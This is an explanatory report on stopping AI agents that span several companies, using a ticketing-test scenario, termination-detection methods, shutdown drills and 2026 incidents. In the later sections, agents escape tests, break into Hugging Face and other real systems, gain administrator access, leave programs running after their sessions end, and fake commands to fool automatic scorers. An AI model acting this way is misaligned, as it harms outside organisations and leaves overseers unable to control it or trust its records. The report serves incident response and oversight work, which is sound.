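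When a run meets a stopping condition, a shutdown controller looks up all the related work. It cancels running and pending tasks, revokes access, and disables schedules and any saved instructions or changed settings that could restart the work. If another agent has already acted on those instructions, that agent's work may have to stop too. Lu specifies the order in only two cases. The controller must disable any task that the agent's silence would trigger before it stops the agent. If a service has to keep operating, a trusted replacement must take over first.

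An independent verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and access that still works. Neither the agents nor the software that carried out the shutdown can change the verifier's criteria or records. The controller may mark a program as cancelled even though the program kept running after the cancellation signal. The verifier would miss that program if it relied on the controller's list, but would find it in the operating system's list of running processes. A pass confirms only the conditions that the verifier checked, so the verifier should also record whatever it could not resolve.

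If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones. In the ticketing test, the operator's records will never include A's calls to B.

### When to cut access before cancelling anything

An orderly cancellation would leave the operator less to repair, because A could finish its current refund, close its tickets and cancel B's fraud check. But at 2 actions a second, A could take 120 more actions during a minute of cleanup, and the operator has to trust A to use them for cleanup.

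Lu would stop activity at once if it could affect real systems or people outside the test, exceeds the agreed limits, or has become too hard to monitor. An immediate stop should not wait for supervisors to agree or for the verifier to finish. In October 2026, US agencies gave similar triggers in voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise organisations to have shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. If none of these triggers applies, for example when the test has only run out of budget, the operator can cancel in an orderly way.

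In the ticketing test, A can lose access to the ticketing service at 14:00 and still cancel B's fraud check at 14:01, because A contacts B directly from the vendor's server. But if only A has the ID of B's task, the vendor could prevent the cancellation by ending A's process too soon. The operator should therefore cut A's access immediately but ask the vendor to copy A's task list before ending A. If A is attacking other companies' systems, the vendor should end it at once and reconstruct the list from logs.

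Cutting A off could itself trigger a task. For instance, A might have left a program on one of the operator's machines that deletes ticket records if A fails to check in. Finding that program first could take hours. The operator can instead suspend the run's scheduled tasks and programs so that they can't react to A's absence, then cut A off and examine what it has suspended. This is easiest if the run has its own machines, because the operator can then suspend everything on them without interrupting other tests. The operator can't suspend a similar program on the vendor's server, so it should warn the vendor that one may exist.

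### A procedure for A, B and C

The operator could stop the ticketing test in these steps:

1. Suspend the run's programs and scheduled tasks inside the environment.
2. Revoke the run's credentials, refuse its calls at the gateway, end its sessions and close its connections.
3. Ask the vendor to save A's task records, cancel everything A delegated and end A's process. Contact the second and third companies at the same time, quoting the run's identifier.
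4. Put unfinished operations on the ticketing service on hold, then let each one finish, cancel it or reverse it.
5. Have a verifier check the environment, and collect reports from the other companies.
6. Keep refusing requests from the run while any item is unresolved.

Software can carry out the first two steps within seconds. The third may take hours, partly because the operator may not know that C exists. The operator has to ask the second company whether B passed on any work, and to whom.

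| What may still be active | What the operator can do | What would confirm that it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and scheduled tasks inside the environment | End them | The verifier finds no such processes or queued tasks |
| A refund already submitted to the ticketing service | End it, by cancelling it or letting it finish | The service's own record shows a final state |
| Requests that use the run's credentials, from any agent | Refuse them | The verifier sends a request with one of the credentials, and the service rejects it |
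| A's process | Ask the vendor to end it | The vendor's process records |
| B's fraud check | Ask the vendor to cancel it and the second company to end it | The second company's task and process records |
| C's payment search | Ask the second company to cancel it and the third company to end it | The third company's task and process records |

The operator can check the first three rows itself but depends on other companies for the last three. It should record which confirmations are vendors' statements, so that nobody later mistakes them for something the operator verified.

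An acknowledgement is weaker evidence than any of these records. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main interface acknowledges an order to suspend changes to shipments. A delegated agent keeps making changes through a separate service, and the deadline for safely cancelling them passes while the human operator is looking at a confirmation.

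The operator can also ask the vendor and its model provider to cut off A's model. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends planning for this. The centre said in August 2026 guidance that emergency controls may need to interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

### Why idle agents can have unfinished work

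Even if all three companies check their agents and truthfully report them idle, C may be searching. Suppose the third company checks C at 14:02 and finds it idle. At 14:03, B sends C a search request and then goes idle. At 14:04, the other two companies check A and B and find them idle, but C has begun the search.

Computer scientists call the general problem termination detection. Mittal, Venkatesan and Peri define a distributed computation as terminated when every process is passive and every channel between them is empty. The channels must be empty because a message still in transit can make a passive process active again.

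Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) devised a method for work that starts at one machine and spreads as machines delegate parts of it. For every message that assigns work, the receiver must eventually return one signal to the sender. Each machine keeps two counts:

- *r*, the number of messages it has received but not yet answered with a signal
- *s*, the number of messages it has sent that nobody has yet answered

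A machine may return a signal if it owes more than one (*r* > 1), or if it owes exactly one and is waiting for none (*r* = 1 and *s* = 0). It therefore holds back its last signal until every machine it delegated to has answered. It must also have no more work to send, and it must return that signal to the machine that first brought it into the computation. Dijkstra and Scholten define termination only in terms of messages, so each agent in a shutdown would also have to finish its own work before sending its last signal.

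In the ticketing test, the counts would change like this:

| Event | Operator's *s* | A's *r*, *s* | B's *r*, *s* | C's *r*, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator gives A the ticket | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A gives B the fraud check | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B gives C the search | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| C finishes and signals B | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B finishes and signals A | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
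| A finishes and signals the operator | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the starting machine's count returns to zero within a bounded number of steps after the work ends, and never before then. To prove the second part, they link each busy machine to the one that first gave it work, which forms a tree with the starting machine at its root. While any machine is busy, a path of unanswered messages connects the root to that machine, so the root's count is above zero.

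The method works for any network, even one where agents delegate in circles. The operator wouldn't need to know that C exists, so agents could use the method without revealing whom they delegate to.

But this method works only if every agent follows the rules, and outside agents have no duty to. Dijkstra and Scholten assume that no machine is "infinitely lazy". If C never sends its signal, B and then A must hold back theirs, and the operator's count stays at 1 forever, whether or not C has stopped. If B breaks the rules and signals before C has finished, the count can reach zero while C is still searching. The count also misses work that spreads without a counted message, for instance when an agent reads instructions in a shared file.

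Shutting down an agent can also break the method. If the second company kills B, nothing is left to receive C's signal or pass one to A, unless the company's own software takes over the counting. The operator's cut-off can block A's last signal too, so the operator would need a separate address that accepts completion signals and gives A no access to anything else.

### An experiment on scoring unfinished work

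Unfinished work can also make a test's score wrong. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* shows this in an experiment from August 2026, which replayed a fixed series of tool calls without a language model so that the agent's behaviour could not vary. One call asked a local service to write a value. The service acknowledged the request immediately and wrote the value after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Each way of scoring had 50 trials per delay, or 200 in total.

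Scoring at the end of the run gave 50 successes out of 200 trials. The score matched the final outcome in the 50 trials without a delay, but not in the 150 with one, because the scorer ran before the write had happened. Scoring the same actions after the write finished gave 200 successes out of 200.

In a third version, the scorer cancelled pending writes and confirmed that they could no longer take effect. This again gave 50 successes, but the other 150 were now confirmed failures. The cancellation made the outcome certain, but it also changed it. An operator that cancels A's pending refund does the same, since the refund might have succeeded if the test had continued.

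The researchers also tested whether a write from one run could affect the next. When both runs used the same stored state, the write changed the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs, again in every case with a delay. It changed none of 200 pairs when each run stored its value under a separate key, and none of 200 when the researchers waited for the write to finish, restored the original value and checked it before the next run. Waiting is necessary because a pending write can undo the reset. If the operator restores the ticketing database while a refund is still in the queue, the refund can appear in the next test.

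The researchers chose the delays and the shared state, so 150 out of 150 and 150 out of 200 don't measure how often these errors occur in real evaluations. They show that the errors can occur even when the agent does exactly the same thing.

The researchers reviewed public documents for ten evaluation protocols. Eight clearly described how they reset or deliberately keep state between runs, but none fully explained what happens to unfinished work. Two explained it partially, six did not mention it, and for two it didn't apply because their tools have no background operations. For example, the documents for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, don't state what happens to live processes when the time budget ends. One person classified all the documents, and the sample was not representative, so the counts apply only to these ten protocols.

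### A record of what is still open

The paper proposes an open-effects record, a list of operations and resources that may still matter after a run ends. An ordinary log may show only that A requested a refund, whereas this record follows the refund until the service reports what became of it. The entries for a refund and for B's fraud check might look like this:

| Field | Refund submitted just before the cut-off | Fraud check given to B |
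|---|---|---|
| Run and task | Run 31, ticket 52 | Run 31, ticket 52 |
| What started it | A's refund request at 13:59:59 | A's request to B, time unknown |
| Who controls it | Operator's ticketing service | Second company |
| Identifier for looking it up | Refund number | B's task ID, held by the vendor |
| Status | Pending | Unknown |
| What could still happen | Money moves in the mock accounts | B asks C for more searches |
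| How it could affect another run | Through the shared customer account | Through B's stored notes |
| Latest check | Ticketing service, 14:01 | None |
| Treatment in the analysis | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The operator updates an effect's entry in the record after each attempt to observe, cancel or remove that effect. If the second company reports that it ended the fraud check at 14:20, the operator enters the report, its time and its source. Software around the tools can create most entries automatically, and agents can report others, but an empty record doesn't prove that no effects are still open.

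### Scoring a run that the operator cut off

Under the paper's rule, an evaluator should assign a final success or failure only when nothing still open could change it. Otherwise, the result is unresolved. How the rule applies to a cut-off run depends on what the test measures.

Suppose A passes the test if it pays the right refund by the end of the day. If the operator cuts A off at 14:00 and confirms that the refund was cancelled, the result is a failure, but the report should identify the operator as the cause. If the service can no longer determine the refund's status, the result is unresolved. Suppose instead that A fails if it ever tries to refund more than the customer paid. If A did so at 13:50, the run is a failure whatever B and C do later, even if they remain unresolved.

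Leaving out unresolved runs can bias the overall result. If 60 of 100 runs succeed, 30 fail and 10 are unresolved, the success rate is somewhere between 60% and 70%. Leaving out the 10 gives 67%, which is accurate only if those runs would have succeeded about as often as the others. That is doubtful if the operator cut them off because the agent was misbehaving. It is better to report the range, along with the number of cut-offs and the reasons for them.

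If B keeps notes about the invented customers, it may recognise them in the next run, so the operator also has to decide whether that run counts as a separate trial. The operator can use new customers and accounts, or analyse the connected runs as one unit, although grouping the runs only corrects the statistics and doesn't stop B.

### Stand-down drills

An operator can test its shutdown procedure by practising it. The stand-down drill that Homeland Security Newswire recommends must be run while agents are working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

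Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a more detailed version for internet providers. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending notification to a vendor and a queued account update, then withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Rather than accepting a green light on a dashboard as proof, someone independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the child tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

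For outside agents, the drill also has to reveal work that the operator can't otherwise observe. The operator could build a visible activity into the task, such as fetching a harmless web page once a minute for as long as the fraud check lasts. The page should be on a separate server outside the boundary, so that the cut-off doesn't block the requests. If requests from the third company keep arriving after the stop, C is probably still working. If they cease, C may have stopped working or only stopped fetching the page, so the third company should still provide its records.

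A drill in which everyone answers the phone and every server works tests only the easiest case. The operator should repeat it with B's server offline when the cancellation arrives, with A's process killed before it cancels anything, and with a harmless program that starts when A stops responding. For each drill, the operator should record when the boundary accepted the last action, when each company ended its work, and whether anything restarted over the following day. The companies have to agree to the drills, but their staff shouldn't know the exact time.

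A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. If a chain independently fails to stop with probability *p* in each drill, the chance that it passes *n* drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A chain that fails one time in seven would still pass 20 in a row about 5% of the time. The operator would need 59 successful drills in a row to rule out a 5% failure rate with the same confidence. Agents may also behave better if they recognise a drill, so the operator should rely on drills mainly to find faults.

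### What evidence to preserve

Shutting down and cleaning up can destroy evidence. Killing a process erases its memory, and resetting the database removes the agent's changes. The operator should therefore cut off access first, then save a copy of the suspended programs and the database before deleting or repairing anything. Saving evidence early also matters because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident later, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

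National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the US agencies' October practices include keeping model weights, environments, network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls, to the extent an investigation needs them. Organisations should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which they can reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning.

In the ticketing test, several companies hold these items. The operator has the gateway's log of accepted and refused calls, the history of each credential, the database and its own messages to the vendor. The vendor has the record of A's steps and reasoning, the model provider has the weights, and the other two companies have the records for B and C. When the operator asks the other companies to stop the work, it should ask them in the same message to preserve their records, since some may delete logs automatically.

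When accounts conflict, the logs of the system that received a request are better evidence than the agent's own report. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of itself as only a claim. But the receiving system's clock can be wrong. If the second company's clock is two minutes slow, its log will show a search that B sent at 14:01 as 13:59, before the stop. Each company should therefore report how far its clock differs from a common reference.

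The evidence also helps the operator decide when to restart. National Law Review reports that the agencies advise rebuilding from verified copies of the software and checking that monitors, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. They also suggest replaying the agent's recorded steps to test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. The operator can replay A's calls to the ticketing service from its own gateway log, but it needs the vendor's records to replay what A did elsewhere.

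## What did the incidents of 2026 show about stopping agents?

In three cases in 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside the test, and the people responsible for them found out days or months later. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during tests with the evaluation company Irregular. Agents at AISI took unsanctioned actions on the public internet. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents got out through software flaws and configuration mistakes, while those at AISI misused internet access the institute had given them.

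OpenAI and AISI ran their own agents, so they could end the agents' processes directly, which the operator of the ticketing test can't do to agent A. Even so, OpenAI took ten days to shut everything down. Hugging Face's position was closer to the operator's, because it had to keep out agents that another company ran.

### The warnings OpenAI had before the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The company controlled the models, the harness and the environment, and had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reviews the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200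 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an alert on 27 June, eleven days before the agents that attacked Hugging Face first reached the internet. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

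On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the store, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online the next day. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents used a different flaw in it to reach the internet. The old credentials no longer worked, but the new runs still depended on a service that agents could exploit.

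### How Hugging Face cut the agents off

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran a command on one at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single worker to having administrative access across several groups of servers. The last recorded action came about 46 hours after the first command.

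Hugging Face's detection system linked several weak signals during the attack. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the system didn't mark the alert as critical or page the on-call team immediately, and that Hugging Face said it lost valuable time as a result. Staff eventually shut down the vulnerable dataset service and cut off the agents' internal access. Blocking a single account or address would have achieved little, because the agents worked from short-lived environments and took on a new identity each time an environment disappeared.

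Hugging Face did this without OpenAI's help. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company said it had revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, but still didn't know which model had powered the agents. It therefore had nobody to ask to stop them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI's responders had found among files the agents had stored. So for a week after the cut-off, OpenAI, which could end the agents' processes, didn't know that its agents had carried out the attack.

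### Ten days to shut down OpenAI's own agents

OpenAI began to stop its agents because of separate activity on its own systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began ending the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a service that stores credentials, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account.

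Ending the runs still left workloads, accounts and repositories to deal with. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked new launches of the benchmark the same day. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the main model's family were shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI identified another version of the model and shut it down too.

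An organisation can therefore control every process and still not know where all of them are. OpenAI has since begun building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, workload or task. A vendor that promises to end "all instances" of agent A would also need to know where each one is running.

### What continued after individual agents ended

Many agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. By that morning, none of the attack's central coordinators that they had identified was still running. Activity fell, but the attack continued. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the forensic report's daily totals of recovered actions, which were 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

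The agents could continue partly because they didn't form a single chain of delegation. Many joined after reading messages in the package store. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to one especially important coordinator. A cancellation request from that coordinator to everyone who received its work, directly or through others, would have reached at most 30% of the sample.

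Agents also prepared for their own runs to end. Some set up programs that automatically sent information back to the other agents after the agent that created them had submitted its answer and stopped running. Lu warns that an agent's ending can trigger further activity, and this is a real example. The agents did this to learn how the benchmark scored answers, but a similar program could do something more harmful.

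Later agents benefited from material that earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found a signing key and related code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. The later agents didn't need to communicate with the earlier ones or run at the same time. If OpenAI had ended every process on 13 July but left the store as it was, the key would still have been there.

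Training may also have preserved some of the behaviour in the main model. OpenAI reports that the model trained during a period when agents could exchange messages through the store and use it to reach the internet. In some training tasks, the model earned a reward after probing systems it wasn't supposed to touch, and such probing became more common during one training run. Stopping an agent doesn't change what its model learned in training, so a new agent running the same model may try the same thing.

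Outside OpenAI, agents had placed files and credentials in a user's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. They had also taken over an application that a customer hosted on the cloud service Modal, and put stolen data in public datasets on Hugging Face. On 11 of Hugging Face's machines, they had created workloads, which could return after someone deleted individual copies. Whoever controlled each account or machine had to clean it up separately.

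The incident also affects how much anyone can trust an agent's records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases they noticed were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automatic scorer. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Either way, an operator should check a vendor's transcript against the receiving services' logs.

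### Tests in which Irregular ran the environment

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have disclosed incidents in tests with Irregular, which provides evaluation environments to model developers. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and AISI as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 past runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access, and identified three incidents in which a model had reached the internet from Irregular's environment, or while interacting with it, and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's production systems. In all three, the task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must break into a target to retrieve a piece of data.

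The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs across the three incidents, or one in about 23,500 of the runs reviewed. Spot checks would probably have missed them. If a reviewer had read a random 1% of the runs, about 1,410 transcripts, the chance of including even one of the six would have been:

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059, or about 6%

The tests divided control much as the ticketing test does. Anthropic could stop its model from replying, and Irregular could close the environment's network connections. Either step would have cut off the activity, but only once somebody had noticed it.

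The division also made the problem harder to recognise. Claude's task in the challenges was to attack a target, so a transcript of an attack would look normal to anyone who believed the target was fictional. To tell that it was real, a monitor would have needed to know how Irregular had set up the network, or to look specifically for signs of internet access, as Anthropic later did in its review. A developer and an environment provider can each reasonably assume that the other is checking whether the target is real. They need to agree before the test who watches for contact with real systems and who stops the run.

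Operators also can't assume that an agent will stop by itself when it discovers that it has left the test. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype) each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

The news site The State of AI dates the earliest incidents to April, so they went undiscovered for at least 82 days before Anthropic's review began. It also reports that, according to Anthropic, two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face could cut the agents off because it had detected them. An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion has no reason to revoke the credentials an agent took or to look for changes it made. Such an organisation may not start to cut the agent off until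 the developer warns it.

### AISI's agents on the open internet

AISI ran both the agents and the environment in its July tests. Its *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). This rate isn't comparable with the much lower one in Anthropic's review, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access from the start and counted unsanctioned actions of any kind, not only break-ins.

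AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, much faster than OpenAI's response. Stopping everything was the simplest order available, and AISI didn't first have to work out which runs had misbehaved.

But stopping the runs couldn't remove what the agents had already published, such as the GitHub messages that later agents used. Removing a public message requires the cooperation of whoever controls the account or the website, and someone may already have copied it. Other people and other companies' agents could also read the messages. If one of those agents had followed the instructions in them, AISI couldn't have ended its process.

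### Where the time went

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | OpenAI | Anthropic controlled the models | AISI |
| Who ran the environment | OpenAI | Irregular | AISI |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, on its own systems; OpenAI, after an alert about separate activity | Anthropic, by reviewing past runs | AISI, after an alert |
| Who cut access | Hugging Face, to its own systems; OpenAI, by ending the runs | Nobody in time to prevent the intrusions | AISI, by ending the runs; GitHub, by suspending some accounts |
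| From first activity outside the test to alert or review | 11.5 days at OpenAI | At least 82 days for the earliest incidents | About 3 days |
| From alert to stop | 5 hours 34 minutes until OpenAI began ending runs; 10 days until the last reported shutdown | None, because the review came afterwards | Within 1 hour |
| What remained outside | Stolen data, credentials and files in outside accounts; workloads on Hugging Face's servers | Intrusions that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed | Public messages that later runs, other people and outside agents could use |

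OpenAI took the first step to end the runs 282 hours after the agents first accessed the internet. About 276 of those hours, or 98%, passed before the alert of 19 July. AISI's figures give a similar share. If OpenAI had begun ending runs as soon as that alert arrived, it would have protected some of its own systems, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses, which examines models' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for. The alert of 27 June did reach staff in time, and they let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, the teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert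 is false.

The agent actions that investigators recovered from the Hugging Face incident averaged about 320 an hour on 11 July. The true rate was probably higher, because investigators didn't recover everything, but 320 is far below the 7,200 an hour in the earlier example of agent A. The agents still gained administrative access across several groups of servers in less than a day. The attack began in earnest on a Saturday, so a response plan that waited until Monday morning would have been too slow.

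### The nearest thing to cutting off a third-party agent

The three cases provide evidence about late detection, divided control and effects that outlast a run. None of them tested the cut-off that the operator of the ticketing test would need. Developers or evaluators ran most of the agents, so the cases provide little evidence of how well an operator can cut off an agent that a vendor hosts.

Hugging Face's response on 13 July comes closest. It closed its own systems to agents run by others, without cooperation from the agents or their developer. Hugging Face says the agents lost access at that time, and Wijk and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts support this. The transcripts come from the agents' side of the boundary, so they are stronger confirmation than the ticketing operator could get from its own logs. But they confirm only that the agents lost access, and OpenAI was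 still running ExploitGym agents six days later.

It's also hard to say how severe a test this was. Many agents' runs had already ended, and the rate of recovered actions had fallen from about 320 an hour on 11 July to about 80 on 13 July. The attack had also done little to further the agents' original aim, so those that remained may have had less reason to keep trying. Agents cut off at the peak might have tried harder to return.

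GitHub, another outside company, also refused agents it doesn't run when it suspended accounts that AISI's agents were using. Hugging Face and GitHub were both protecting public services from uninvited agents. The ticketing operator, by contrast, issues A's credential and can arrange a contact at the vendor beforehand. That should make A easier to identify and cut off, but the incidents provide no measurement of this. They also don't show what happens when a stop order has to pass through B and C at two further companies.

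Much of the evidence comes from the organisations involved. OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand transcripts, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or events after 13 July, so the times for OpenAI's shutdown come from its own report. No independent forensic team has confirmed Hugging Face's reconstruction either, according to noze. Failures are also more likely to be published, because an operator that cuts off an agent at its first bad request may have no incident to disclose.

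## Who else can stop the agent, and who is obliged to?

While agents were attacking its servers in July, Hugging Face didn't know who ran them, so it had nobody to ask for help. The operator of the ticketing test knows who runs agent A. Several companies besides the vendor could stop A or limit what it does, but they usually have no duty to act at the operator's request unless a contract creates one.

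### Five parties with power over agent A

| Party | What it can switch off | How the operator can find it | Who else a stop could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor that owns A | A's process, its calls to the model and the tasks it gave B | The operator issued it the credential for the test | Other customers, if the vendor can't single out the run |
| The model provider | Replies to the vendor's calls | By asking the vendor | Everything else the vendor runs on the same key |
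| The company that hosts the vendor's server | The server, or the vendor's whole account | From public registers of internet addresses | Every service on that server or account |
| Issuers of A's other credentials, such as the second company | A's access to the services that check them | From the vendor's list of A's credentials | Other agents that use the same credential |
| The services A acts on | A's requests, at their own boundaries | From the vendor's records, or from a complaint | Few others, if the service can recognise A |

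The vendor is the best party to call first because it can end one run without stopping anything else. It needs the run's identifier to do this, since it may be running the same agent for hundreds of other customers.

A model provider may be unable to tell which of the vendor's calls come from A. If the vendor uses one key for all its products, blocking that key stops all of those products. The operator can ask the vendor to use a separate key for the test and to name the provider that issued it. The vendor should also name any second provider that A's harness can switch to, because otherwise A may continue with another model.

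To find the hosting company, the operator can look up the address that A's requests come from in the address register. If the requests pass through a proxy, this will lead to the proxy's host instead. A host may also want evidence before it disconnects a paying customer. The vendor's administrators have finer controls. In its advice on responding to AI threats, Google Cloud tells customers to revoke the roles of an account suspected of taking data until the investigation is over, and to delete a service account (an account that software uses) once they are confident that this is safe. The operator can't take these steps itself, but it can ask the vendor to take them.

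Issuers differ in what they can withdraw. Buildkite, which automates software builds, lets a customer's administrators revoke OAuth tokens across their organisation without contacting support. According to Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, this doesn't affect personal API tokens, browser sessions or OAuth tokens issued without refresh tokens, and it doesn't prevent new authorisations. If the operator asks the second company to revoke A's access, the operator should also ask which kinds of credential that covers and whether A can get a new one.

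Ending A also doesn't remove access that A has created for something else. If A has created an account on the second company's database, the vendor can end A, but the second company has to find and remove the account. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes a similar problem after attackers compromised application identities connected to ConnectWise's cloud backup service. Microsoft found that the attackers had tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' environments, and that some environments had new credentials or changed permissions. ConnectWise could disable its own connections, but it couldn't establish what had happened in every customer's environment.

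### When the vendor runs an open model itself

A vendor can download a model and run it on its own server instead of renting one, if the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are publicly available. The model's developer can stop distributing the weights but can't disable copies that others have downloaded, so the operator has no model provider it can ask to stop the agent.

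If the vendor also owns the server, no hosting company can switch it off. The vendor alone controls A's model, harness and process. If the vendor can't or won't stop A, the operator may have to persuade the vendor's internet provider to disconnect the server, or go to court. Neither is likely to work within minutes.

Self-hosting makes no difference at the operator's boundary. The ticketing service refuses A's credential whichever model A uses, and the second and third companies can do the same.

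### The US key practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act outside their limits. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

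"Super intelligence" (SI) here means artificial intelligence, not a system that surpasses humans. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The order treats the two terms as covering the same technologies. An "SI agent" is therefore an AI agent, and A would count as one.

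The agencies define an SI control incident as one or more agents taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise limits the operator has set. These limits may define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. NSA (2026) describes such incidents in its press release as having real-world impacts, but the definition does not require them to affect anyone outside.

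Suppose A exports the ticketing service's customer list. This could be a control incident if A chose to do it on its own, but not if A was following an instruction that a customer had planted in a ticket, because the agencies would treat that export as instructed. The operator has to cut A off in both cases, so it shouldn't use the definition of a control incident to decide when to stop a test.

The definition also assumes a single operator that directs the agent and sets its limits. In the ticketing test, the vendor writes A's instructions and the operator sets the limits on the environment. They need to agree beforehand which of them can declare an incident.

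NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. They also recommend a policy that sets out how to respond to each defined scenario and is enforced automatically. Organisations should pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, because a copy on another machine could keep working after the developer shut down the original.

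National Law Review reports that the agencies also recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and investigating whether those were involved. This would be useful if A's vendor were running other agents with the same fault, but the operator can't pause them itself.

The agencies advise organisations to revoke the credentials an agent has accessed. TechRadar notes that this covers only credentials "under the organization's control". The vendor could follow the advice fully and still leave A's token for the second company's service working.

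The practices do more for third parties on communication. Organisations should set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders. A reporting channel would have helped Hugging Face only after it had worked out which company to contact.

The co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the practices neglect the organisations that agents reach. He says about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October involved an outside party, and that none of those victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects that the practices recommend monitoring the model, harness, host and network but not identities and access tokens. This matters to the ticketing operator, which can't monitor A's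 model or harness and depends heavily on its own records of accounts and tokens. The summary in National Law Review also includes no practice for getting another company to shut down an agent it hosts.

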